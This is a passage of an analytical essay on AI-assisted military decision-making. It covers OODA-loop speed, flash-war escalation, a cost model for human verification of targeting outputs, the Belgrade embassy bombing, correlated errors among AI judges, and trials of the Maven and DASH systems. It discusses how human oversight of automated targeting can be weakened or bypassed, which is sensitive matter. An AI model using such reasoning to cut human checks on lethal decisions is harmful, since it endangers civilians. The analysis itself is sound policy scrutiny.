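Boyd's admirers also have evidence that does not depend on German memoirs. Chet Richards, who published Spinney's essay on his website, cites the Soviet invasion of Manchuria in August 1945, which Boyd considered a superb example of the blitzkrieg. The Soviets won in eleven days. The Japanese had not expected an attack before the spring of 1946, and the Soviet command had secretly moved much of its force some 6,000 miles from Europe. But the Soviets also had more men and far more guns, and they achieved surprise through three months of concealed preparation. It is hard to say how much fast decisions contributed to the victory, and most of the famous cases have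 the same problem, because good armies tend to be fast, well trained and well informed all at once.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The arguments so far apply to any fast side. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay ask what happens when the speed comes from AI. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and match these to the four steps of the loop. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as working out from a film what a truck is carrying. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which increases demand for what is used with it, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. AI should therefore make human judgment more valuable.

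The trucks at the river show how the two differ. Suppose the software estimates a 90 per cent chance that they carry ammunition rather than families. If the commander thinks that killing families would be five times as bad as destroying ammunition would be good, he should fire at any confidence above 83 per cent, so 90 is enough. If he thinks it would be twenty times as bad, the threshold is 95 per cent and he should not fire. The software can produce the estimate in an instant, but it cannot determine how much worse killing families would be. If it finds two hundred trucks a night where the staff used to find eight, somebody has to make many more of these judgments.

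Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that how useful machines are in war depends on the data available and the judgments required. They expect full automation where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Where data are plentiful but judgments are difficult, as in intelligence and planning, they think people and machines should work together. They leave strategy to people because it usually combines poor data with difficult judgments. They consider poor data combined with a clear goal the risky case, because a machine can then act efficiently against the wrong target.

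Goldfarb and Lindsay also question whether a side that keeps losing the exchanges will lose the war. An enemy who cannot solve a problem as fast as an AI has good reason to change the problem. If the software looks for trucks without lights, the enemy can switch on the lights, or carry the ammunition in vehicles that no commander wants to be seen attacking. They therefore expect that wars with AI could become longer and less decisive. This forecast about strategy had little direct evidence behind it in 2020, but it exposes a gap in the argument from speed, because completing more decision cycles gives a side an advantage only while both sides are working on the same problem.

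In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson, a political scientist at Aberdeen, also wants to keep people in the decision, but for a different reason. He considers orientation the step that machines do worst, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay treat it as prediction, which machines do well. Orientation requires guessing at an explanation for something new, which an algorithm trained on past data may be unable to do in a situation with no precedent. The officer who realised that the villagers might be driving without lights for fear of aircraft, for example, thought of an explanation that was not among the software's labels.

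Johnson is most persuasive about the consequences of a faster decision cycle. People who are tired, rushed and flooded with data tend to let a machine think for them, so a faster cycle can encourage automation bias. Restricting AI to small tactical decisions cannot contain the effects, because a single strike on the wrong convoy may have political consequences. Johnson also describes mission command, in which a senior officer sets the aim and juniors who know that officer's intentions choose the means. This speeds up the force without handing orientation to software.

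The broader claim, that AI cannot reliably complement human understanding of war, is weaker. Johnson argues that war is non-linear, so small causes can have huge and unpredictable effects, but human forecasters fail to predict these too. Johnson admits that human decisions in such conditions are far from perfect, so the issue is which errors people and machines make, and whether either can catch the other's. The article is also partly out of date, because Johnson was thinking of narrow systems trained on static datasets, and newer models cope much better with unfamiliar problems. They still do not settle value judgments, such as how much a village is worth.

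### Missile defence and other deadlines

Michael Raska makes the most optimistic case for speed in *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. It appeared three months before his April 2025 warning about a digital fog of war. A super OODA loop is a largely autonomous cycle that runs faster than any person could respond. Raska expects such loops to develop over the next two decades, along with uncrewed aircraft that manoeuvre before an opponent can detect them. He cites present evidence from Ukraine, where AI can review in seconds drone footage that might take people hours.

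People are a bottleneck when sensors produce more film than anyone can watch, and they can't carefully consider a target they never notice. Elise Annett, a researcher at the US National Defense University, extends this argument to whole campaigns in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026). Annett argues that operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and on networks now interact faster than unaided people can follow, so the advantage shifts to whoever can coordinate them at computer speed. Annett proposes keeping people involved but varying their role, with a person approving each step when there is a danger of escalation and supervising less closely when speed matters more.

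Missile defence is the strongest example for the advocates. If a radar detects a missile 100 kilometres away, flying at two kilometres a second, the missile will arrive in fifty seconds. It would hit before a staff with a ten-minute cycle had finished orienting, and even a thirty-second check would use up most of the time left for an interception. Against a dozen missiles at once, a person could hardly do more than start or stop an automatic system. In these conditions, requiring someone to verify every target would in effect leave the ship or city undefended.

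The example shows that some tasks have deadlines and that a defence which misses its deadline is worthless. It does not show that faster is better in general, because once an interceptor can launch in time, a further gain of two seconds may add little. The trucks at the river impose no such deadline. If the staff wait ten minutes for the patrol, the trucks may get away, but they will not destroy the headquarters. A command post that the enemy has located is an intermediate case, with a few minutes to move.

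Missile defence also suits automation better than most targeting does. Commanders can deliberate before the battle, as Raska's reference to pre-set protocols implies, and write a rule that anything approaching the city on a certain path at a certain speed is a target. Speed and course also reveal more about an incoming missile than video footage reveals about a truck's cargo. But a rule written in peacetime can select the wrong target when something unexpected meets its conditions, and fifty seconds leave little chance to correct the mistake. An army that cites missile defence to justify faster decisions about buildings or vehicles needs to show that those decisions are as urgent and rest on equally clear evidence.

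### When both sides speed up

If two headquarters with decision cycles of ten and thirty minutes cut them to one and three minutes, the faster one still acts three times for every action of the slower. Neither gains on the other, but anyone outside the contest has less time to respond. If a call between the two capitals takes half an hour to arrange, the two sides could take forty actions between them before the leaders spoke, up from four at the old speeds.

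Writers on autonomous weapons call the worst outcome a flash war, after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon American share prices, already down, plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced the start to an investment fund's program that was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and passed them quickly back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading for five seconds.

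No one had to intend a crash, because each program was following its own rule and reacting to the effects of the others. Something similar could happen between two air-defence networks on a tense border. One side's software recommends switching on its targeting radars as a precaution. The other side's software classifies this as preparation for an attack and recommends moving launchers forward, which the first side's software then detects. Every recommendation is reasonable given the last one, and officers who have thirty seconds to respond may approve them all. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, in which machine speeds led to quicker escalation and the machines did not respond to signals of restraint as people might have. A wargame can show that such a sequence is plausible, but not how likely it is.

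In some ways the analogy exaggerates the danger. A trading program can send thousands of orders in a second at almost no cost, whereas an army has to move launchers, load weapons and eventually stop for fuel. These delays interrupt the spiral and give people time to think, although they provide less protection in cyberattacks or between missile forces already on alert. Governments also have strong reasons to avoid a war, and they can order their forces to hold fire. Unlike the trading programs, which executed their own orders, a decision-support system has to wait for a person's approval.

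In other ways war would be worse. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but armies cannot undo a strike. The traders all saw the same prices, whereas enemies hide their intentions and try to mislead each other's sensors. Most importantly, the futures exchange could stop all trading at once, and nobody has that power over two opposing armies. Each side would have to pause without knowing whether the other would do the same, and if it believes that the faster side wins, it has a reason to keep going.

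## Theory: what checking a machine's output costs, and what makes a check independent

Checking is often the easiest thing for a hurried staff to cut, because nobody notices its absence until something goes wrong. Whether they should cut it depends on four quantities. A check is worth making if

p × c × H > D

where p is the chance that the machine's output is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, H is the harm avoided by catching it, and D is the cost of the delay.

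A level of confidence that justifies firing when no check is possible may not justify skipping an available check. The commander at the river, who thought killing families would be five times as bad as destroying ammunition would be good, could fire at 90 per cent confidence if he had no alternative. Suppose, though, that a patrol could reach the road in ten minutes and would recognise families 80 per cent of the time, with one chance in four that the trucks get away first. If destroying the ammunition is worth one unit, waiting avoids 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 units of harm on average and loses at most 0.25 units of benefit, so he should wait.

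The rule leaves out one cost. Checkers sometimes reject a sound recommendation, and the force then loses a legitimate target. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an analysis by Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman, counts such false alarms alongside misses in deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. With false alarms added, the rule becomes

p × c × H > D + (1 − p) × f × V

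where f is the chance that the check rejects a sound output and V is the value of acting on it.

All these numbers are estimates, and armies have often estimated badly when careers were at stake. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated their counts of enemy dead to please their superiors. A targeting system's error rate is also easy to misjudge. An army that seldom checks will find few errors, so p will look low and checking will look like a waste of time. The rule is probably more useful for showing which quantity a decision depends on than for calculating an answer.

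### A thousand targets in a day

The rule treats each target separately, but a staff has to divide limited hours among all of them. In an invented example, a headquarters' software recommends 1,000 targets in a day, of which 2 per cent, or 20, are wrong. A 30-minute check catches 80 per cent of the errors, so checking every target catches 16 and misses four. This takes 500 analyst-hours, which is a day's work for 42 people on 12-hour shifts, or about 31 hours for each error caught.

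A staff of 20 has 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target. They could give every target a short check, or give 480 targets the full half-hour and leave the other 520 unchecked. If they choose the 480 at random, they will catch between seven and eight errors and miss about 12. The short check is better if it catches more than 38 per cent of errors. Whether it does depends on the work involved. A quarter of an hour may be enough to compare coordinates with a list, but not to find and study new film.

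Checking targets at random is also wasteful. The staff could instead spend their half-hours on buildings in towns, where a mistake would do the most harm, and on targets that are unlikely to move, such as a warehouse, where a delay would matter least.

False alarms can matter more than the delay. If the checkers wrongly reject 5 per cent of the 980 sound targets, a full day of checking loses 49 of them and prevents 16 wrong strikes. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong strike does more than about three times as much harm as a sound one does good. Most people would accept it if the wrong strikes would hit a village, but perhaps not if they would hit empty fields.

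### When the checker uses the same record

In the example so far, a careful checker has some chance of catching any error. Suppose instead that 10 of the 20 errors come from an outdated record, such as a list that still shows a barracks where there is now a clinic, and that the checkers consult the same record. They catch 8 of the other 10 errors but none of those from the record, so 12 remain. More time would hardly help, since even checkers who caught all the other errors would miss these 10.

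Adding a second team that repeats the check with the same list hardly helps either, since it reduces the 12 errors to only 10.4 on average. If the second team uses different evidence, six errors remain even if it catches only half of those it sees. A mediocre independent check can therefore catch many more errors than a careful check that uses the same source as the machine.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away. CIA director George Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, traced the mistake to an intelligence officer who had the headquarters' street address but needed coordinates. None of the officer's three maps showed the building, so the officer estimated its position with a land-navigation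 technique that gives only approximate locations.

In one of several reviews that followed, reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database, which Tenet called a "circular process". Others looked for embassies, hospitals and similar sites nearby and found none, because every database that listed the embassy still had it at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away.

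The reviewers had time to catch the mistake. The officer worked out the location in mid-April, three weeks before the strike, and the CIA held three meetings on the target. Some American officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody reviewing the target consulted them. The best warning came from an intelligence officer who heard of the target by chance and remembered information from years earlier that placed the agency a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and found supporting evidence that evening, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he tried again on the day of the strike, the aircraft was already on its way. Even he did not suspect that the building was an embassy, but his doubt was based on information from outside the target file.

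At the same hearing, the deputy secretary of defence, John Hamre, said that senior officers normally did not question a target's location when they approved it (*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, 1999). He thought they would have questioned it if the file had described how the location was found. One remedy he suggested was to add that description, with stricter standards for office buildings in cities than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise from the air. The description would take a few lines and show a reviewer how much the location depended on one person's estimate.

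Hamre also wanted to balance checks against the need for efficient operations in wartime, and the low rate of known errors is some reason to agree with him. American forces had attacked more than 900 targets, and he knew of no other case in which they had chosen a legitimate target but located it in the wrong building. At one error in 900, a check that catches 80 per cent of errors would prevent one wrong strike for every 1,125 targets checked. At that rate, sending someone to look at each site might not be worth the risk, but telephoning a diplomat who had served in the city would surely be worth the effort. The true rate may have been higher, since the Pentagon had not yet explained 14 of the 30 incidents of unintended damage.

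An outdated record may also have contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US intelligence maps did not show that the site had changed from military to civilian use. But journalists could identify the school from open sources, as the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog points out.

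### From deciding to approving to setting limits

A staff can also save time by letting the software do more on its own. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described the degrees of automation on a ten-point scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000).

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts |
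| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few, or one | Decides |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | Approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person objects in time | Vetoes |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when it is programmed to | Sets limits beforehand and looks at results |
| 10 | Acts without informing the person | Sets limits beforehand, if at all |

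Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when analysts fall behind. Suppose the 20 analysts properly check 480 randomly chosen targets and never reach the other 520. At level 5, nobody attacks those 520, so the military loses opportunities, and about two wrong targets among the 480 get through. At level 6, the software orders attacks on the 520 once the time for objections runs out, and about 12 wrong targets get through.

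Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the scale separately to four functions, which correspond roughly to Boyd's four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A targeting system might be at level 5 for choosing, because an officer has to approve every strike, and close to level 10 for analysis, because the officer never sees the film that the system labelled. When officials promise a human in the loop, they are usually referring only to the choice of action.

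The scale describes arrangements better than it predicts behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex systems, agree with another researcher that such models may not describe what operators do in those systems, leaving a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. Two officers at level 5 could work quite differently if one has a second source at hand and the other has a queue of forty targets.

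In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that process intelligence from those that recommend targets. They worry more about systems that recommend targets, because these let people hand over the choice of whom to kill, and the wording of a recommendation may incline an officer to accept it. But they add that both kinds can make the same mistakes. A safeguard applied when a target is recommended may therefore come too late, because an intelligence system may have mislabelled a clinic as a barracks weeks earlier.

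### White's "predict-act" and its safeguards

Sam White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that armed forces are moving towards the top of this scale without quite noticing. White describes three stages. In the first, software merges observation and orientation into "recognition". An F-35 fighter's computers, for example, combine radar, camera and data feeds into one picture on the pilot's visor. In the second, the software moves from recognition to anticipation, mapping out what an enemy might do next. In the third, anticipation and decision merge into prediction, and Boyd's loop becomes "predict-act". The software calculates a single outcome with a confidence score, and if the score passes a preset threshold, the action follows with no human decision in between.

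White's clearest examples of predict-act are systems such as Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, which defend against missiles and other fast threats, and Ukrainian drones that finish an attack by themselves when jammed. He has less evidence of predict-act in slower decisions, such as which buildings to strike, although he says commanders increasingly authorise courses of action in advance.

Setting a threshold in advance means applying the decision rule before anyone knows the details of the case. White wants commanders to require near-certainty in a murky crisis, where a mistaken attack could start a war, and to accept less certainty in a fast defensive fight, where waiting could be fatal. This is consistent with the rule, since H dominates in the crisis and D in the defensive fight. He also wants systems to default to restraint under uncertainty, with circuit-breakers and filters that alert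 commanders to possible deception.

A confidence threshold works only if the scores match the software's accuracy in this war and this district, so that about 95 in 100 labels scoring 95 per cent are correct. With a stale record, the software may be highly confident that a building matches the barracks in its database, and be right about the match, when the building is no longer a barracks. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent would then remove many blurred images and doubtful vehicles but leave all ten errors from the stale list.

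White also proposes special teams that would try to fool their own side's systems before an enemy does, and random audits that would force staffs to rebuild by hand the reasoning behind a machine-made plan. The audits should keep people in practice, and they might reveal that a plan rests on a single old entry. But a staff that rebuilds the reasoning from the same data will normally get the same answer. An audit is independent only if some of the auditors start from other evidence. The special teams could help by planting an out-of-date record in an exercise and seeing whether anyone notices.

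A commenter on White's article objected more broadly that thresholds, audits and similar measures are necessary but "manage outputs" and leave orientation unprotected. Orientation determines which predictions seem plausible and which anomalies anyone notices, and a confidence score reflects choices people made about data, labels and rewards months or years earlier. The commenter also disputed White's comparison with the psychologist Gary Klein's research on experienced leaders, who recognise a situation quickly instead of comparing options. In Klein's account, these leaders also notice what is missing, imagine how a plan might fail and build a causal story. Software that classifies patterns may replace only the quick recognition and give people fewer chances to practise the other skills.

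The commenter proposes a deliberate pause, its length depending on the level of command and the consequences. During the pause, staff ask whether a label is a fact or a probability, and which single indicator would most change their assessment. The second question is better because it directs people to evidence they do not yet have. At the river, that indicator might be whether anyone in the trucks is carrying a child. But the pause takes time, and it achieves little if nobody can then go and look.

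### What distrust costs

Advocates of military AI reply that these arguments leave out the deaths caused by delay. Suppose a mortar is shelling a camp and kills one soldier every ten minutes on average. Three soldiers would then die during a 30-minute check. If 2 per cent of such targets are wrong and the check catches 80 per cent of the errors, the commander would save more lives by striking without the check unless a wrong strike killed more than about 190 people.

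In *The Boyd Loop Explanation of Artificial Intelligence for Policy Makers*, Yanoschik and Jones (2024) compare current fears about AI with earlier unease over radars that located enemy artillery and automatically triggered return fire, and over devices that automatically countered roadside bombs. They say that educating leaders was critical to winning acceptance for those systems. They want leaders to address the current fears too, so that the United States can keep pace with its rivals. Both are retired Army officers who work for the contractor SAIC at an Army laboratory.

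As with missile defence, the comparison works best for narrow tasks with direct physical evidence. A radar track of a shell back to its origin is good evidence that a gun is there, but not of who else is nearby.

Yanoschik and Jones also report that in a series of experiments from 2019 to 2023, soldiers were very cautious with an AI-enabled command system at first, and that later groups trusted it sooner and did better. Early distrust may have held soldiers back, but the laboratory was also improving its guidance on how to use the system, so the later groups may have had better reasons for trust.

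Training can increase trust without making it more accurate. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, expect soldiers to extend mission command to machines by giving them an aim and limits. They recommend constant practice in simulations so that leaders become familiar enough with the systems to trust their outputs and withstand the tempo. They also want every soldier to learn how someone could manipulate the data. Experiments have found that people can miss errors in advice they have learned to rely on, so simulations would serve both purposes if the machine were sometimes wrong in them.

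### Could machines do the checking?

An obvious way to speed up slow checks is to automate them. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one existing tool, Palantir's Collateral Concern Check. It searches within a set distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites. It always consults the global No Strike List, a register of certain civilian facilities, and commanders can add other data sets.

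In the thousand-target example, a tool like this could make verification both faster and better. Suppose it compares every recommendation with fresh local data and flags 100 of them, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The staff of 20 now have 2.4 hours for each flagged target. If they catch 14 of those 15 errors, six of the original 20 remain, which is close to what 42 people achieved by checking everything.

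The tool's value depends on current local data. In Belgrade, a search of the official databases for the area around the target would have taken a second and found no embassy. A tool that searches the same outdated list as the targeting software may even do harm, because the officer will see what looks like a second confirmation. Adding a current commercial map, or a list of buildings that aid agencies occupy, would give the tool a real chance of finding errors in that list.

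According to the legal forum Just Security, the training data for military image-recognition models appear to leave out protective emblems and humanitarian logos or treat them as background, and tests do not check whether a model recognises them. Two such models could both classify an aid convoy as military because neither was trained to recognise its markings.

Using several models sounds like a way round this, but research on language models suggests that it adds less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for instance on whether one sentence followed from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

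k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, against about 94 per cent if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases.

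Using more accurate models may not make a check more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a different type of model does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised models at grading written work, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. These studies used text, and models that detect vehicles may behave differently. But an army that buys a second model as a safeguard should measure how often both models are wrong on the same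 case, which it can do with a few hundred cases with known answers.

A model that reads different evidence is a more promising checker than another model that reads the same evidence. People still have to collect that evidence and keep it current, and Tenet told Congress that database work was often the first activity to stop when resources were tight, because people saw it as unrewarding. But much of this work can be done before a war, when spending half an hour correcting an embassy's address doesn't delay a strike.

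## Exercises and trials: how much time AI saves

A half-hour check is a much more serious delay for a staff that prepares a strike in five minutes than for one that takes a day. The US armed forces have been trying to cut that preparation time from a day to five minutes, mainly with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staffs choose targets and weapons. Officers have reported enormous time savings in exercises, but they have reported much less about mistakes.

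### From sensor to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Two accounts explain how the present platform works: CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army developed it. The steps are roughly these:

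1. Drones, satellites, radars and signals-intelligence units send in their data. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. The platform puts data from these sources on one map, together with the positions of friendly forces.
3. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
4. An analyst confirms or rejects the model's label.
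5. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or guns that could attack it by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. The proposal goes up the chain of command. If a commander approves it, the user sends the order from the same screen and then watches the result.

Language models, a later addition, let analysts ask questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible plans.

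Most of the time saved comes from the first three steps and from the handovers between steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to need eight or nine systems, and people moved detections from one to another by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people spent 97 per cent of their time assembling the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

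If Cukor's split is right, a 100-minute job consisted of 97 minutes of collecting and three of analysis. Software that made the collecting instantaneous would make the whole job 33 times faster without taking a second from the analysis. So a large gain in speed does not prove that anyone is thinking less. A hundredfold gain would, because it would leave one minute for everything. (Cukor was speaking in an interview and not reporting a time study, so the split is only a rough guide.)

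A single screen can also make checking easier, since an analyst who doubts a yellow box can quickly look at radar data for the same place. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people can validate the labels. But being able to reject a label doesn't mean analysts often do, and CSIS gives no error rates from before or after Maven. In the fourth step, analysts also usually review the same image the model used, so they don't verify the label independently.

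### From experiment to standard equipment

Maven had just over 20,000 users in 2025, according to MeriTalk. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. In March, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year, giving it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and is spreading to logistics and budgeting.

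The official in charge of Maven training at one US Army centre said that units were receiving the system so fast that instruction had to follow as quickly as possible. Instructors there were preparing an eight-hour course for operators, which is probably long enough to learn the interface but leaves little time to learn where the models fail.

The software also changes while it is in use. The language model in Maven was Claude, made by Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Results from exercises with Claude would not automatically apply to a replacement, which may be better or worse.

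### What each trial compared

| Trial | Reported result | Who reported it | Baseline | Were errors reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence, 2020 | Targets engaged in tens of seconds | The Army's chief of staff | Tens of minutes, origin not stated | No |
| 18th Airborne Corps, by early 2024 | About 20 people match an older targeting cell | Probasco, from interviews | Over 2,000 people in the Iraq war | No |
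| Maven exercise, 2025 | Minutes from sensing to engagement | Head of the agency that ran Maven's image analysis | Hours | No |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Ten plans in about eight seconds | US Air Force | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Partly |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Plans in under a minute, 97% usable from the best tool | US Air Force | About 19 minutes, 48% usable | Yes |
| Courage Lethality, 2026 | About seven seconds from detection to decision | An air-defence officer in I Corps | None stated | No |

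The Project Convergence figure comes from a speech by General McConville in March 2021, reported by Breaking Defense. In the exercise, the Army connected prototypes from its laboratories on one network. A large saving is plausible, because a computer can pass on coordinates much faster than a clerk can retype them. But McConville did not specify which events marked the start and end of the measured time. A howitzer shell takes most of a minute to fly twenty kilometres, so for artillery the measurement probably ends when the gun fires. He also did not say whether "tens of minutes" was the Army's usual time or a slow case.

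### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with its contractors. Soldiers tried a new version of the software after every 90 days of development. They began with simulations and later fired live rounds at practice targets. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University, reported that the corps had matched the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the older cell had more than 2,000.

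Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They studied how the Army had managed the project and deliberately left out operational details, so the study does not define "performance". It might mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else.

The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work either. At least 21 companies took part in Maven's development, and Probasco saw their engineers sitting beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them and fixing problems. If the 2,000 included support staff and the 20 did not, the ratio exaggerates the gain. The older cell was also fighting a war, and its computers were two decades older. Still, even if the corps really needed 200 people, that would be a tenfold saving, and software very likely contributed to it.

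Later writers have sometimes overstated the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco compared staff numbers. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) similarly presents the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as something Maven can already do. It apparently cites a May 2025 speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), who described the goal as a vision that Army leaders were trying to meet, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

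If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds each from two people. Some decisions would need less, because the goal includes dismissing targets as well as choosing them, and a person can dismiss an obvious tractor in a moment. But 72 seconds is too short for a patrol to reach a road, and hardly long enough for an analyst to find and study new footage.

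Whitworth said that one unit's targeting cell had cut its time from hours to minutes in a recent exercise. C4ISRNET reported that by August 2024 the 18th Airborne Corps could complete a "target pass" in under a minute, faster than in its early exercises. Neither figure shows how many targets were wrong.

Probasco did find signs of healthy scepticism. Early on, one soldier said the technology did not work. Soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and its developers improved it. Operators also sometimes switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. These people had worked with the system for months alongside its developers, which may not be true of most of the 100,000 people who use it now.

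### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has run better-designed comparisons. In 2025 it held three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in which companies built planning tools and the Air Force compared the tools' output with that of human crews. After the first experiment, it claimed that AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

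The task in DASH 2 was to choose the best available weapon for a target already identified. Six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. People using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds a solution, one person would need more than 50 hours to read one company's output.

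Accounts of the plans' quality differ. In an official article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley says the software was as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that not all the machine-made plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts could be true if the human crews made as many errors. The Air Force put one tool's validity rate at 70 per cent, which a single adjustment would have raised above 90.

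Errors like these reduce the 400-fold advantage because somebody has to find them. If a planner needs two minutes to check a plan and 70 per cent of the plans are valid, the planner will read 1.4 plans on average to find a valid one, which takes just under three minutes. The human crews took about five minutes per plan, so the software would deliver its first usable plan less than twice as fast as a crew that never made a mistake. Its lead would be bigger over a crew that made mistakes.

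DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the strongest evidence for AI in any of these exercises. American, Canadian and British operators had an hour to solve problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a drifting naval vessel. They took around 19 minutes, and assessors judged 48 per cent of their plans viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that the best tool scored 97 per cent. If that result held generally, commanders would not have to choose between speed and accuracy.

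The gap would probably be smaller in practice. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, listed several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which the computers retained but people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up all the data and rewritten the written guidance for its software. The one-minute time does not include that preparation, and an enemy may not allow time for it.

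The 97 per cent also comes from the best tool, while the 48 per cent covers the human crews as a whole. Choosing the best tool after the test favours the machines in this comparison. The Air Force published the percentages without the number of plans behind them. Weather, which had caused subtle errors in DASH 2, entered the test only through organisers' announcements that an airfield had closed or a flight was late.

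Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for turning a problem into an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, making one instantaneous would shorten the process by about 8 per cent. Other tools could speed up other steps, and the Air Force planned more trials for 2026.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more. Such trust seems reasonable in a draft that planners expect to correct, but it would be worrying in a list of targets awaiting approval.

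### Army exercises in 2026

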